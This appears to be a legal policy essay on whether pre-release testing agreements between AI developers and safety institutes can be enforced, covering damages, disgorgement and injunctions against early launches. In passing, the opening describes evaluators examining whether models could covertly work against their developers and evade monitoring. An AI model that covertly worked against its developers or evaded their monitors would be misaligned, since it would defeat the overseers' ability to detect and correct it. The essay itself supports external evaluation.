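Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may access, depending on what each assessment needs. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible researchers. Apollo has six people and four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will work under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

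OpenAI describes its arrangements with METR in less settled terms. It says METR "would" set its own priorities in examining the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results). The parties have only "preliminarily agreed" on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. An English court might treat a preliminary agreement to do something later as an agreement to negotiate, which is unenforceable under *Walford v Miles*.

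Mowshowitz reproduces Apollo's summary of its publication terms, which are unusually detailed. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects the conclusion. It cannot publish what employees have told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

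If OpenAI cut off the checkpoints in the second month, Apollo could presumably sue, but the loss would be hard to price and Apollo needs OpenAI's cooperation for future work. Its right to publish an account of the restriction is more useful, because Apollo can alert the public the same day without going to court. However, none of the access and publication terms above sets a launch date or lets an assessor postpone one, and the assessments focus on training and internal use.

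A regulator is not a party to these agreements and ordinarily could not enforce them, but the parties could give it that right. Since 1999, English law has let a third party enforce a term if the contract expressly provides for it, and American courts recognise intended beneficiaries in a similar way. A clause that named UK AISI or CAISI and entitled it to the assessor's findings ten business days before release would give a public body a contractual right without a new statute, though OpenAI would have to agree to the clause.

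### OpenAI's memorandum with California

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have challenged the plan in court. He did not, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with him.

That exchange makes the memorandum the best example of a potentially binding agreement between a frontier developer and a public enforcer. Giving up or settling a genuine legal claim is good consideration in both American and English law, so OpenAI can't easily argue that its promises were a gift. The attorney general also had clear authority over the subject. A company that makes concessions to end a law officer's investigation must expect him to hold it to them, which is evidence that OpenAI intended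 to be legally bound despite the memorandum's noncommittal title.

The commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that month concern how it governs itself. They preserved a safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board, with power to stop a model's release. If OpenAI abolished the committee, Bonta would have clear grounds to sue and could use his powers under charity law as well as contract. He would have a much weaker case if the committee reviewed a risky model and approved it. The power to block a release belongs to the company's own directors, and the attorney general has no evident right to have an examiner inspect a model before release.

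The memorandum is still a useful precedent for how a regulator might get a binding access right. OpenAI wanted to restructure without a lawsuit, and Bonta could offer that. CAISI and UK AISI mostly offer technical help, which a developer may value but can launch without. A government department could offer more, such as a large procurement contract that requires 30 days of pre-release testing.

### Washington's request to keep models from UK AISI

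A dispute in September and October 2026 shows how little a claimant would have gained from the existing agreements. The US government asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US testing was complete, then reversed its position. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, had already referred to the US government's "priority access" under the August framework.

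UK AISI was the obvious party to complain, since a model that reaches it after the American tests may arrive only a day before launch. It would have needed a contract to bring a claim against a developer, and the memoranda disclaim one. It could have tried to show that a signed test plan for a particular model was separately binding, like the accepted orders in *Rose and Frank*. That argument would have depended on whether such a plan existed and included a start date.

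A claim against the US government would have been weaker. English law makes it a wrong to induce someone to break a contract (*Lumley v Gye*, 1853), but without a binding contract there is no breach to induce. The United States could also have relied on state immunity in a British court. In US courts, the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits against the government, excludes claims for interference with contract rights.

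A developer probably could not have sued the US government over the request, because American courts generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request that a company may decline usually has none. A developer that ignored the request and sent its model to the UK government would probably not have breached a contract, unless its agreement with CAISI contained an exclusivity clause. Executive Order 14409 does not require exclusivity. Companies may still prefer to comply, and GPT-5.6 was delayed in 2026 without an enforceable access right.

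If the developers had been bound by a British contract, Washington's request would have been no defence to a claim, because a request doesn't change anyone's legal duties. A company could have given this as its reason for declining the request. A formal American order might have been a defence. Since *Ralli Brothers* (1920), English courts have generally refused to enforce a contractual duty if performing it is illegal in the country where it must be performed, and a developer would usually provide access from servers in the United States. Washington had shown that it was willing to issue such orders when it sent Anthropic an export-control directive in June.

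### When a broken promise is a deceptive statement

Developers publish many of their promises, and a company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow may break the law against deception even if it owes no contractual duty to anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that a contract existed or that the company intended to deceive.

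The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement by holding companies to their public statements. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of sharing members' personal information without permission after promising not to. The members did not need to sue for breach of the privacy policy. California's courts have applied similar law to statements about a company's internal conduct. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court allowed a consumer-protection claim over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes.

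An AI developer would face the greatest legal risk from false statements of existing fact. If a system card reported that UK AISI had tested the released model for 30 days, when it had tested an earlier checkpoint for three days, the statement would be false when published. The difference might well matter to a hospital or bank choosing between two models. A knowingly false statement to CAISI about which model a company had supplied could also be a federal crime.

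Promises about the future are harder to challenge. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged embedded evaluators with "employee-level" access. The November programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Mowshowitz also concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge. OpenAI could answer that it has announced only a first phase and that Altman set no deadline. Anyone alleging fraud would normally have to show that Altman did not intend to keep the promise when he made it, and a pilot that falls short is weak evidence of that. The FTC would not need to prove intent, but it would have to show that the pledge misled customers about something relevant to buying or using ChatGPT.

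Commitments in general language can also be hard to enforce. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a US federal appeals court dismissed investors' claims over a health insurer's statements about its commitment to integrity and compliance, because the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. A promise of "robust internal controls" seems similarly generic, unlike "We will hire an external auditor by 31 December." British consumer regulations of 2008, since replaced, made this distinction explicit by treating a broken commitment in a code of conduct as misleading only if the commitment was firm and verifiable.

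The FTC, a state attorney general, or in some cases customers and investors who have lost money could bring a claim, but CAISI and UK AISI could not. It is uncertain whether the FTC would want to sue, because Duball observed that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. Consumers may never learn of a promise made in an unpublished agreement, so secrecy also protects a developer from these claims.

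The larger limitation is that deception law mainly requires companies' statements to be true, and a developer can meet that requirement by changing the statement. In the hypothetical case, the developer could announce on day 3 that it has ended the institute's examination early and will launch the next day. Its earlier promise might still have misled people who bought subscriptions because of it, but customers who read the announcement would know the facts, so a court would have little reason under deception law to stop the launch.

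A settlement can go further, because the FTC and state attorneys general often close deception cases with an order that dictates the company's future conduct, and violating the order is itself punishable. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating it. An order requiring 30 days of outside testing before each release would oblige a developer to wait. But the regulator would first need a broken promise to bring a case, so the order could cover only later releases.

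## What money a regulator could recover for a broken access agreement

Suppose the agreement in the hypothetical case is a binding contract that requires the developer to wait, and the developer launches on day 4 anyway. If the institute sues for money, it will probably recover only part of its wasted costs or a token sum, unless the contract fixed an amount in advance. Courts have occasionally gone further and taken the profits of someone who broke a promise to a government. The two best-known cases concern intelligence officers' memoirs, and a company that launches a model early differs from those officers in ways that mattered to the judges.

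### The ordinary measure

Contract damages are meant to put the claimant, as far as money can, in the position it would be in if the other side had kept its promise. English judges trace this rule to *Robinson v Harman* (1848), and American courts apply much the same one. If a mill fails to deliver flour that a baker had agreed to buy for $200 a tonne, and the baker has to buy it elsewhere for $230, the damages are $30 a tonne.

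If the developer had waited, the institute would have had 27 more days of testing and a fuller report. It doesn't sell its reports, so it would not have earned more money, and it might have had less after paying for the extra testing.

Under the rules restated in the UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018), a claimant must prove that the breach left it worse off, financially or otherwise. If its interest in the contract was purely financial and it can't show a financial loss, it gets nominal damages, a token sum that records the breach. The institute's interest isn't purely financial, so it can argue that it lost the knowledge it would have gained from access. But that knowledge has no market price, so a judge may find no basis for awarding more than a token sum.

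Such awards can be very small. In *Surrey County Council v Bredero Homes* (1993), a council sold land to a builder that promised to keep to an existing planning permission but then built more houses than it allowed. The council received £2 because the extra houses caused it no financial loss. Lord Nicholls criticised that result in the House of Lords in *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000), one of the two memoir cases.

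Public bodies have a stronger claim to money when someone damages their property. In *The Mediana* (1900), a harbour authority recovered money for losing the use of a damaged lightship, although it had a spare and never rented lightships out. Lord Sumption explained in the 2018 UK Supreme Court case that the law treats an owner's exclusive control of property as having monetary value in itself. The institute has no such control over the model, which belongs to the developer.

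### Costs the institute could prove

A claimant can instead ask for the money it spent in reliance on the contract. Simmons & Simmons' *Developments in contract* explains that courts allow this because they presume the promised benefit was worth at least what the claimant was prepared to spend to get it. The presumption covers benefits other than profit, but the defendant can rebut it.

The closest English example is a dispute between an NHS trust and ATOS, an IT company hired to digitise health records. The contract was worth almost £5 million and the trust claimed £7.9 million, according to SCL's *New High Court Judgment on Limited Liability* (2017). The claim included software licences, staff and contractors, as Allen & Overy's *Uncertain but not unenforceable* notes. ATOS argued that a clause excluding liability for lost profits defeated the claim. The judge disagreed, because the trust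 was seeking compensation for the loss of a benefit other than profit. She decided only preliminary issues, so the ruling supports this type of claim but does not show how much the trust could have proved.

The institute could therefore probably still recover its costs if an access agreement excluded only "lost profits". A broader exclusion of liability, like those in many model research agreements between US agencies and companies, could prevent it from recovering those costs too.

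Suppose the institute spent £120,000 on building tests for the new model, £60,000 on contractors and £40,000 on computing reserved for the 30 days, a total of £220,000. The developer would argue that half the tests will work on the next model, which reduces the loss by £60,000, and that the cloud provider refunded £30,000 for unused computing. That leaves £130,000. If the developer keeps the institute's accounts open after the launch, it can also argue that the remaining tests went ahead, so little of the spending was wasted.

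Salaries are harder to recover, because the institute would have paid its permanent staff anyway. In *Aerospace Publishing v Thames Water* (2007), the Court of Appeal allowed a company to claim for diverted staff time on the assumption that the staff would otherwise have earned it revenue. An institute that sells nothing can't easily rely on that assumption. Its claim would be stronger if it had records showing which other evaluations it postponed for this one.

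### A sum agreed in advance

Liquidated damages avoid most of these arguments. The case that helps a safety institute most is the House of Lords' decision in *Castaneda and Others v. Clydebank Engineering and Shipbuilding Co., Ltd* (1904). A Scottish shipbuilder had promised the Spanish government several torpedo-boat destroyers and agreed to pay £500 a week for late delivery. It delivered late, then argued that the delay had cost Spain nothing because a warship earns no money. It also argued that ships delivered on time would have been sunk with the rest of the Spanish fleet in the war of 1898.

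The judges rejected both arguments. Lord Halsbury pointed out that without an agreed sum, lawyers would have had to cross-examine Spanish officials on how many hostile expeditions four more destroyers could have stopped. The parties had fixed a figure to avoid that. An institute suing for ordinary damages would face a similar question about what it would have found in 27 days. Lord Davey added that a court judges the sum as of the date of the contract, so a developer could not escape payment by showing that its model turned out to be harmless.

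English courts will not enforce these clauses if they amount to a penalty, which the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) defined as a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in performance of the promise. The court enforced a term under which the seller of an advertising group would forfeit the last two instalments of the price if he competed with the buyer. In a case decided with it, the court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who overstayed a two-hour limit at a retail park by almost an hour. The car park's manager had lost nothing measurable, but the judges took into account the landowner's interest in keeping spaces free for shoppers.

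A safety institute could rely on that reasoning to justify a sum well above its own costs, because its interest in testing a model before release is public safety. It would also benefit from the UK Supreme Court's strong initial presumption that well-advised parties of comparable bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. If a clause required the developer to pay $1 million for each day of examination lost, the total in the hypothetical case would be $27 million, and an English court might well enforce it. A court would be less likely to enforce a flat $27 million for any breach, because the developer would owe as much for answering a question late as for launching without any tests.

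American courts leave less room for interests other than compensation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, the agreed sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1907), the Supreme Court let the government deduct $35 a day for late gun carriages. But in *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), it refused to make a supplier of dried eggs pay the agreed sum for missing an inspection deadline. The eggs had passed inspection by the time the government wanted them shipped, so the delay could not have caused a loss.

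A developer would cite *Priebe* to argue that a missed examination of a harmless model costs the government nothing. The institute could answer that the eggs in that case were inspected before shipment, whereas the model was released before its examination was finished. Its case would be stronger if the contract included the basis for the damages figure, for example by listing the cost of urgent testing after a launch and of warning hospitals and power companies.

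The English penalty rule applies only to sums payable on breach, so lawyers could avoid it by writing a contract that lets the developer launch early for a fee of $27 million. An early launch would then be lawful, and the institute would have given up the developer's duty to wait in exchange for the fee. A careful drafter would specify that payment does not give the developer permission to release. No frontier developer is publicly known to have agreed to either kind of clause with a safety institute.

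### The price of a release from the promise

If the contract contains no agreed sum, the institute might claim the fee it could reasonably have charged to release the developer from its promise. In *Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes* (1974), a builder put up houses in breach of a restriction that benefited a neighbouring estate. The houses did not lower the estate's value, and the judge declined to order their demolition. He awarded the estate's owner 5% of the builder's expected profit as the likely price of the owner's consent.

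*Morris-Garner* narrowed this remedy. One of the defendants had sold her half of a business for £3.15 million, and both had promised not to compete with it for three years. Within a year they were competing through a new company, which they later sold for £12.8 million. The lower courts allowed the old business to claim what it could hypothetically have charged to release them from their promise. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge to measure the business's actual loss, which its expert had put at between £3.4 million and £4.6 million.

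The court held that the release price measures a claimant's loss only when the broken right was itself a valuable asset, such as the right to control land, intellectual property or confidential information. A promise not to compete did not qualify. An access right probably wouldn't either, because the breach takes nothing of economic value from the safety institute. The institute's unwillingness to sell doesn't matter, because the court imagines a willing seller.

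The institute may have a better claim if it sues early. Since 1858, an English court that could grant an injunction but decides not to has been able to award damages instead. It may use the release price to calculate them. The court must have had jurisdiction to consider an injunction when the case began. An institute that files on day 3 and fails to stop the launch might therefore recover more than one that files on day 10. With an open-weight model, a claim filed after publication might come too late for this remedy.

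If the judge expected the 27-day head start to bring the developer $100 million in profit and awarded 5% of it, as in *Wrotham Park*, the regulator would recover $5 million. But 5% is not a fixed rate, and the law on this remedy remains unsettled. *The Damage in Negotiating Damages* argues that *Morris-Garner* still leaves it unclear when and why courts will award such sums.

### Snepp's book and Blake's royalties

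Disgorgement is measured by the developer's gain, so a court does not have to price the institute's loss. The leading American case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980), is also the closest decided case to a broken promise of pre-release testing. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised to publish nothing about the agency without its prior approval. He made much the same promise when he left in 1976. He then published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review, although he had led officials to believe that he would.

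The government sued over the missed review and conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The trial judge ordered Snepp to submit future writings for review and imposed a constructive trust on his profits, meaning the law treated the money as the government's. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. An appeals court upheld the order about future writings but removed the trust, leaving the government with nominal damages and possible punitive damages if it could prove further wrongdoing to a jury.

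The Supreme Court restored the trust without hearing oral argument. The majority reasoned that nobody could quantify the harm and that nominal damages were "a hollow alternative, certain to deter no one". A trial over punitive damages might have forced the CIA to reveal the secrets that the review was meant to protect. The majority also relied on the CIA director's testimony that sources had stopped cooperating after Snepp's book and others like it.

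Justice Stevens, writing for three dissenters, argued that Snepp had earned nothing by skipping the review. Because the book contained no secrets, the CIA would have had to clear it unchanged, and Snepp would have made the same money. Stevens also noted that the government had told the court it was content with the appeals court's remedy. Forty years later, the government relied on similar promises to submit to review when it sought an injunction against John Bolton's book.

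George Blake had done far more harm. He joined the British intelligence services in 1944, signed an undertaking not to disclose official information in the press or in a book, and spied for the Soviet Union from 1951. He was sentenced to 42 years in prison in 1961 and escaped to Moscow in 1966. Jonathan Cape, a London publisher, published his autobiography in 1990. The publisher had agreed to pay him advances of £150,000 and still owed him about £90,000 when the Crown sued.

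By then the information in the book was no longer confidential. The lower courts held that Blake no longer owed the Crown a fiduciary duty, the kind of strict duty of loyalty that binds a trustee. The Court of Appeal nevertheless froze his royalties. The House of Lords held that the Court of Appeal had no power to do so, but by four to one it awarded the Crown a sum equal to what the publisher owed Blake, as a remedy for breach of contract. Counsel had found no earlier case in which a court had openly made such an award.

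Lord Nicholls limited the remedy to exceptional cases in which damages, an injunction and similar orders are inadequate. He suggested asking whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the defendant's profit-making activity. A cynical and deliberate breach would not be enough by itself, nor would one that let the defendant make a more profitable deal elsewhere. Lord Hobhouse dissented, partly because the Crown could have sought an injunction before publication and chose not to.

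### Would a court take a developer's profits?

*Snepp* helps the institute in one important way, because under its reasoning a developer could not defend an early launch by proving that the model was safe. Snepp broke his promise by denying the CIA a chance to check his book, whether or not it contained secrets. The institute might also show that one company's breach had made others less willing to submit their models, much as the CIA's director testified that sources had become nervous.

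But both authors learned what they knew while working inside an intelligence service, and their promises protected that service's secrets. A developer that submits a model for testing is mostly sharing its own secrets. The comparison would be closer if the developer received classified information during testing, which is possible under CAISI's 2026 agreements. Even then, the government would have a stronger claim for a leak of that information than for an early launch.

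The relationship between developer and regulator is a larger obstacle. Snepp's agreement opened by acknowledging that he was taking up "a position of trust", and the majority treated him as a fiduciary. The House of Lords decided Blake's case in contract, but Lord Nicholls described his undertaking as closely akin to a fiduciary obligation. A developer, by contrast, negotiates with an institute at arm's length, and the developer's directors owe their loyalty to the company. Launching early to beat a rival would look much like the deliberate, more profitable breach that Lord Nicholls considered insufficient by itself to justify an award of profits.

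Lord Sumption's explanation of *Blake* in *Morris-Garner* (2018) gives the institute a better argument. He said the Crown could recover because its only interest in Blake's promise was a governmental one that money could not measure, and it was too late for an injunction. Both points could apply to a safety institute after a model has launched. But he was writing separately, and the majority confirmed only that *Blake* allows the remedy in exceptional circumstances.

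In American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution* (2011) supports disgorgement for a deliberate, profitable breach when ordinary damages give the claimant too little protection, even if the party in breach isn't a fiduciary. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the Supreme Court cited that rule after Nebraska took more river water than an agreement between the states allowed. It ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and $1.8 million of its own gain. The case is weaker authority for a claim against a company, though, because the agreement was also a federal law and the court has unusually broad powers in disputes between states.

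Even if a court allowed disgorgement, it would have to separate the profit caused by the breach from the profit the developer would have made anyway. Justice Stevens's objection is strongest here. The developer could lawfully have launched on day 31, so its sales from then on mostly don't count. Suppose the new model earns $10 million a day in profit, but its predecessor would have earned $8 million a day from the same customers. The early launch added $2 million a day for 27 days, or $54 million, not the $270 million the model earned in that time.

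The developer's true gain could be larger if the early launch won customers who would otherwise have signed long contracts with a rival. It could be larger still if the examination would have found a flaw that took six weeks to fix. The institute can't prove it would have, because the developer cut the examination short. English courts sometimes resolve doubts against a party whose wrongdoing made the facts hard to prove, but the institute would still need some evidence of a flaw.

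### Harm to people outside the contract

The most serious harm from an early launch might fall on someone other than the institute, such as a hospital attacked by criminals using the model. The institute generally couldn't claim for the hospital's loss, because contract damages compensate the claimant for its own loss. The hospital could sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and that the launch caused the attack.

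A government might suffer some of the harm itself. UK AISI is part of the British government, so if criminals used the model to attack a department's computers, the Crown could try to recover the repair costs under the contract. It would have to prove that the missing 27 days of tests would probably have revealed the weakness and that the developer would have fixed it. Without a power to block the release, the government could not have stopped a launch on day 31 with the weakness still there. English courts can award compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome, but Lord Sumption warned in *Morris-Garner* that they need more than guesswork to value that chance.

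The danger to others is more useful as evidence of why the promise mattered. It could justify a larger liquidated sum, as the interests of shoppers and landowners did in the parking case, and it would support the claim that the institute had a legitimate interest in preventing an early launch. It also helps to show that money is the wrong remedy. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a man had sold his coal business to his nephew, who promised to pay the man's widow £5 a week after his death. The nephew stopped paying. The man's estate had lost almost nothing, so damages would have been small, and the House of Lords instead ordered the nephew to keep his promise.

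## When a court would order a developer to hold a release under a contract

A safety institute about to lose 27 days of testing could ask for an order like the one in *Beswick*, arguing that damages would be almost worthless. No court has yet ruled on such a request over an AI model, but the closest English cases suggest that a judge would probably stop the launch in the hypothetical case if the contract expressly forbade release before day 30. An American federal judge would require more proof, which the institute might not be able to supply in a day.

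### Ordering access or forbidding release

The institute could ask for either of two orders. Specific performance is an order to carry out a promise, and would require the developer to keep the interface open, supply the helpful-only model and answer questions until the 30 days were complete. An injunction enforcing a negative promise (a promise not to do something) would forbid the developer to release the model until the institute had had its 30 days.

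Judges are reluctant to order specific performance when they would have to supervise an ongoing relationship. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket chain closed a loss-making shop that it had promised its landlord to keep open until 2014. The House of Lords refused to order it to reopen the shop, partly because the parties might have returned to court repeatedly to argue about whether it was running the shop properly. Lord Hoffmann distinguished an order to carry on an activity from an order to produce a result, which a judge can check once. A judge could easily check whether the developer had delivered the helpful-only model by noon on Friday, but an order to cooperate with examiners for a month would carry a much greater risk of repeated disputes.

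A ban on release is easier to police than an order to give access, and it may lead to access indirectly. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an opera singer had promised to perform at one London theatre and nowhere else, then signed with a rival. The judge could not make her sing, but he barred her from singing for the rival and noted that this might lead her to keep her original engagement. Similarly, a developer that can't sell its new model until the examiners finish has a good commercial reason to help them.

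### A ship sold for scrap

English judges take their approach to promises not to do something from *Doherty v Allman* (1878), in which a landlord objected to a tenant's plan to turn old store buildings into houses. Lord Cairns said that if people "with their eyes open, contract that a particular thing shall not be done", a court holds them to it, however large or small the injury. The landlord lost because the lease contained no such promise. Later judges have kept a discretion to refuse such an order, as Edwards (2019) explained in *Priyanka Shipping Ltd v Glory Bulk Carriers PTE Limited* when he applied the rule to a ship.

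A Singapore company sold an old bulk carrier for about $9.6 million on terms that the buyer would demolish it and not trade it. The seller's group ran other ships and wanted to reduce the oversupply that was holding down freight rates. Scrap prices then fell while freight rates rose, so the buyer asked for permission to trade. The seller refused, but the buyer used the ship for two coal voyages and agreed to a third on the eve of the trial.

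Watson Farley & Williams' *Commercial Disputes Weekly* (2019) reports that the seller was entitled only to nominal damages for the two voyages. Edwards nevertheless banned the ship from further trading. He held that courts ordinarily enforce a promise not to do something by injunction, even if the claimant can't prove any damage. To avoid the injunction, the party who made the promise must show that it would be oppressive or unconscionable, which takes more than hardship. The buyer would lose around $760,000 if it scrapped the ship, but that meant only that it had made a bad bargain. It also couldn't rely on its obligations to the customer for the third voyage, because it had taken them on knowing that a ban might follow.

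Like the seller, a safety institute would have a genuine interest in the promise but no loss it could easily measure. A court would have little sympathy for a developer that signed up launch customers on day 3 and had to disappoint them on day 4.

But the institute benefits from this rule only if the developer promised not to release. A promise to provide 30 days of pre-release access is positive, so the institute would have to persuade the judge that it implies a promise not to release earlier. English courts do enforce implied negative promises, but the developer could dispute the implication, and the breach would then no longer be clear.

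A court may refuse to enforce even an express ban if doing so would not secure what the claimant wants. In *Tye v House* (1998), the owner of a golf course had promised not to negotiate with other buyers. The judge lifted an injunction against him because he was still free not to sell to the claimant, and damages were a suitable alternative. A developer could similarly argue that a ban on release is pointless because the institute has no power to refuse the launch once its 30 days of testing end. The institute could answer that it had bargained for those 30 days, which the ban would protect in full.

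### What an English judge would need by tomorrow

Edwards ruled after a trial. On day 3 the institute has time only to seek an interim injunction, and English courts usually decide those by the steps in *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), a patent dispute over surgical stitches:

1. The judge asks whether there is a serious question to be tried. The claim need not be likely to succeed, but it can't be frivolous.
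2. If damages after a trial would compensate the claimant adequately, and the defendant could pay them, the judge normally refuses the order.
3. If damages would not be adequate, the judge asks whether the claimant could compensate the defendant for an order that proved to be wrong. If it could, that favours granting the order.
4. If there is still doubt, the judge considers the balance of convenience, meaning which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. When the two sides are evenly matched, the judge tends to leave things as they are.

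The institute would do reasonably well on these steps. It has a signed contract, damages for lost testing would be close to nothing, and leaving things as they are would keep the model unreleased. But the *American Cyanamid* test relies on a later trial to correct any mistake. A trial here would come months after day 30, so tomorrow's ruling would settle whether the developer has to wait. In *NWL v Woods* (1979), the House of Lords held that in such cases the judge should also weigh how likely the claimant is to win at trial. An institute whose contract promised access without forbidding release might fail here, because its claim is arguable but not strong.

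Courts treat a clear breach of an express promise not to do something (a negative promise) more strictly. In *Araci v Fallon* (2011), the jockey Kieren Fallon had agreed to ride the horse Native Khan when asked and not to ride against it. On the Monday before the Epsom Derby, he texted that he would not ride it, having agreed to ride a rival. According to NIPC Law's *Injunctions* (2011), the owner applied for an injunction on Wednesday, a judge heard the case on Thursday and refused on Friday, and the Court of Appeal reversed him on the morning of the race. Harris (2011), in *Hold your horses*, reports that Fallon learned only hours before the start that he could not ride, and describes the case as the first Court of Appeal decision on the interim test for negative promises.

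The first judge had thought damages adequate because the contract fixed them at a minimum of £30,000 for each race missed. The Court of Appeal held that this clause covered Fallon's failure to ride Native Khan but not his riding against the horse, which would cause a loss much harder to assess. *Araci v Fallon*, a case summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, adds that the balance of convenience does not apply to a clear breach of a promise not to do something. Only special circumstances, such as a restraint of trade contrary to public policy, justify refusing the order. A clause that fixed damages at $1 million for each lost day of testing would therefore not necessarily prevent an injunction, provided the money was not the price of permission to launch.

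If the developer had expressly promised not to release the model, the institute could go to court with the contract, the launch announcement and the access logs for the first three days. It would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

### The four factors in an American federal court

American federal courts do not start from a presumption in favour of enforcing negative promises. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent, and an appeals court applied a general rule that a permanent injunction should follow. The Supreme Court rejected the rule. According to the opinion, which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has published in full, creating a right is distinct from providing a remedy for its violation. The claimant must show:

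- that it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- that money would not compensate it adequately;
- that the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction;
- that the injunction would not harm the public interest.

*eBay* was a patent case, but federal courts have since applied its test much more widely, including to contracts. Four justices worried that some firms use the threat of an injunction to extract exorbitant licence fees. That concern would not apply to an institute that wants only to finish its tests.

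The leading case on orders before trial is *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because of the risk to marine mammals. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) held that the harm must be likely, and that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the groups' interests in any event. According to Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), the claimant must also be likely to win, and the balance of hardships and the public interest must favour an injunction.

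On day 3 the institute would ask for a temporary restraining order, an emergency injunction that a judge can grant within hours. The order generally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for up to 14 more, which would cover the missing 27 days. Some federal appeals courts require a stronger case when an interim order would give the claimant everything it could win at trial.

The signed contract and the announced launch date would help the institute show that it was likely to win. Irreparable harm would be harder to show, because the institute would have only three days of results, none of them alarming, to support an argument that criminals were likely to misuse the model.

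A better argument is that the institute would lose the chance to examine the model before release. Once the public has the model, nobody can give the institute 27 days to find a flaw that the developer could fix before anyone was exposed to it. That loss is certain, and money can't restore it. The developer would answer that testing can continue after the launch and that the report will be just as accurate. The institute could counter with sworn statements about earlier models in which the third or fourth week of testing revealed a flaw that the standard tests had missed.

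On the balance of hardships, the developer would lose revenue, but only because it had to keep a promise it chose to make. The public interest factor is harder to predict. The developer might present evidence from banks or hospitals that wanted the model to repair their software. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security, as the Supreme Court did in *Winter*, so the US government would have a stronger claim on this factor than a private evaluator would. A private evaluator could easily lose if officials testified that the military needed the model immediately.

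State courts have their own tests. California's judges weigh the likelihood of success against the harm to each side, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. That would help the state's attorney general if he ever asked a court to delay a release under his memorandum with OpenAI.

### Declaring the harm irreparable in advance

Many commercial contracts include a clause in which the parties agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm. The clause doesn't bind an English judge, but it can help the party seeking an injunction. In *Warner Brothers v Nelson* (1937), a film studio asked the court to stop the actress Bette Davis from working for anyone else in breach of her contract, which described the harm from a breach as irreparable. The judge said that parties can't contract themselves out of the law, but he treated the clause as evidence that an injunction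 was more suitable than damages, and he granted one.

American courts disagree about whether a contract clause can establish that a breach would cause irreparable harm. In *Dominion Video v. EchoStar* (2004), a federal appeals court held that such a clause was not enough on its own. Delaware's courts give these clauses much more weight. In *Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012), a building-materials company had used a competitor's confidential information in a hostile takeover bid, after agreeing that money would not be a sufficient remedy for a breach of confidence. The Delaware courts held that this clause was enough to establish irreparable harm and halted the bid for four months.

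*Martin Marietta* is a useful precedent for an institute because the court enforced a contract by imposing a long delay on a major business decision. An access agreement under Delaware law, with an irreparable-harm clause and an express ban on release, would probably have the best chance of winning an order from an American court. But federal law normally governs a federal agency's contracts, so such an agreement would suit a private evaluator or a state better than CAISI. Whatever law applies, the irreparable-harm clause will be more persuasive if it explains the harm, for instance by stating that examiners can't recreate pre-release testing after a launch.

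### Who pays if the order proves wrong

Suppose the judge stops the launch, and a trial a year later establishes that the contract never forbade it. On the earlier figures for the profit from an early launch, the order has cost the developer about $54 million. Whether the order was wrong depends on whether the developer had a duty to wait, not on whether the model proved to be safe.

In England, a claimant must normally promise the court to compensate the defendant if an interim injunction proves wrongful. The Crown is often excused from this promise when it is enforcing the law, but the House of Lords explained in *Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State* (1975) that the Crown is treated like any other claimant when it asserts a contractual right. UK AISI would therefore need the government's approval, within a day, to risk a sum far larger than its testing budget for the model. The risk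 is small if the contract expressly bans the release, but much larger if the institute is relying on an implied ban.

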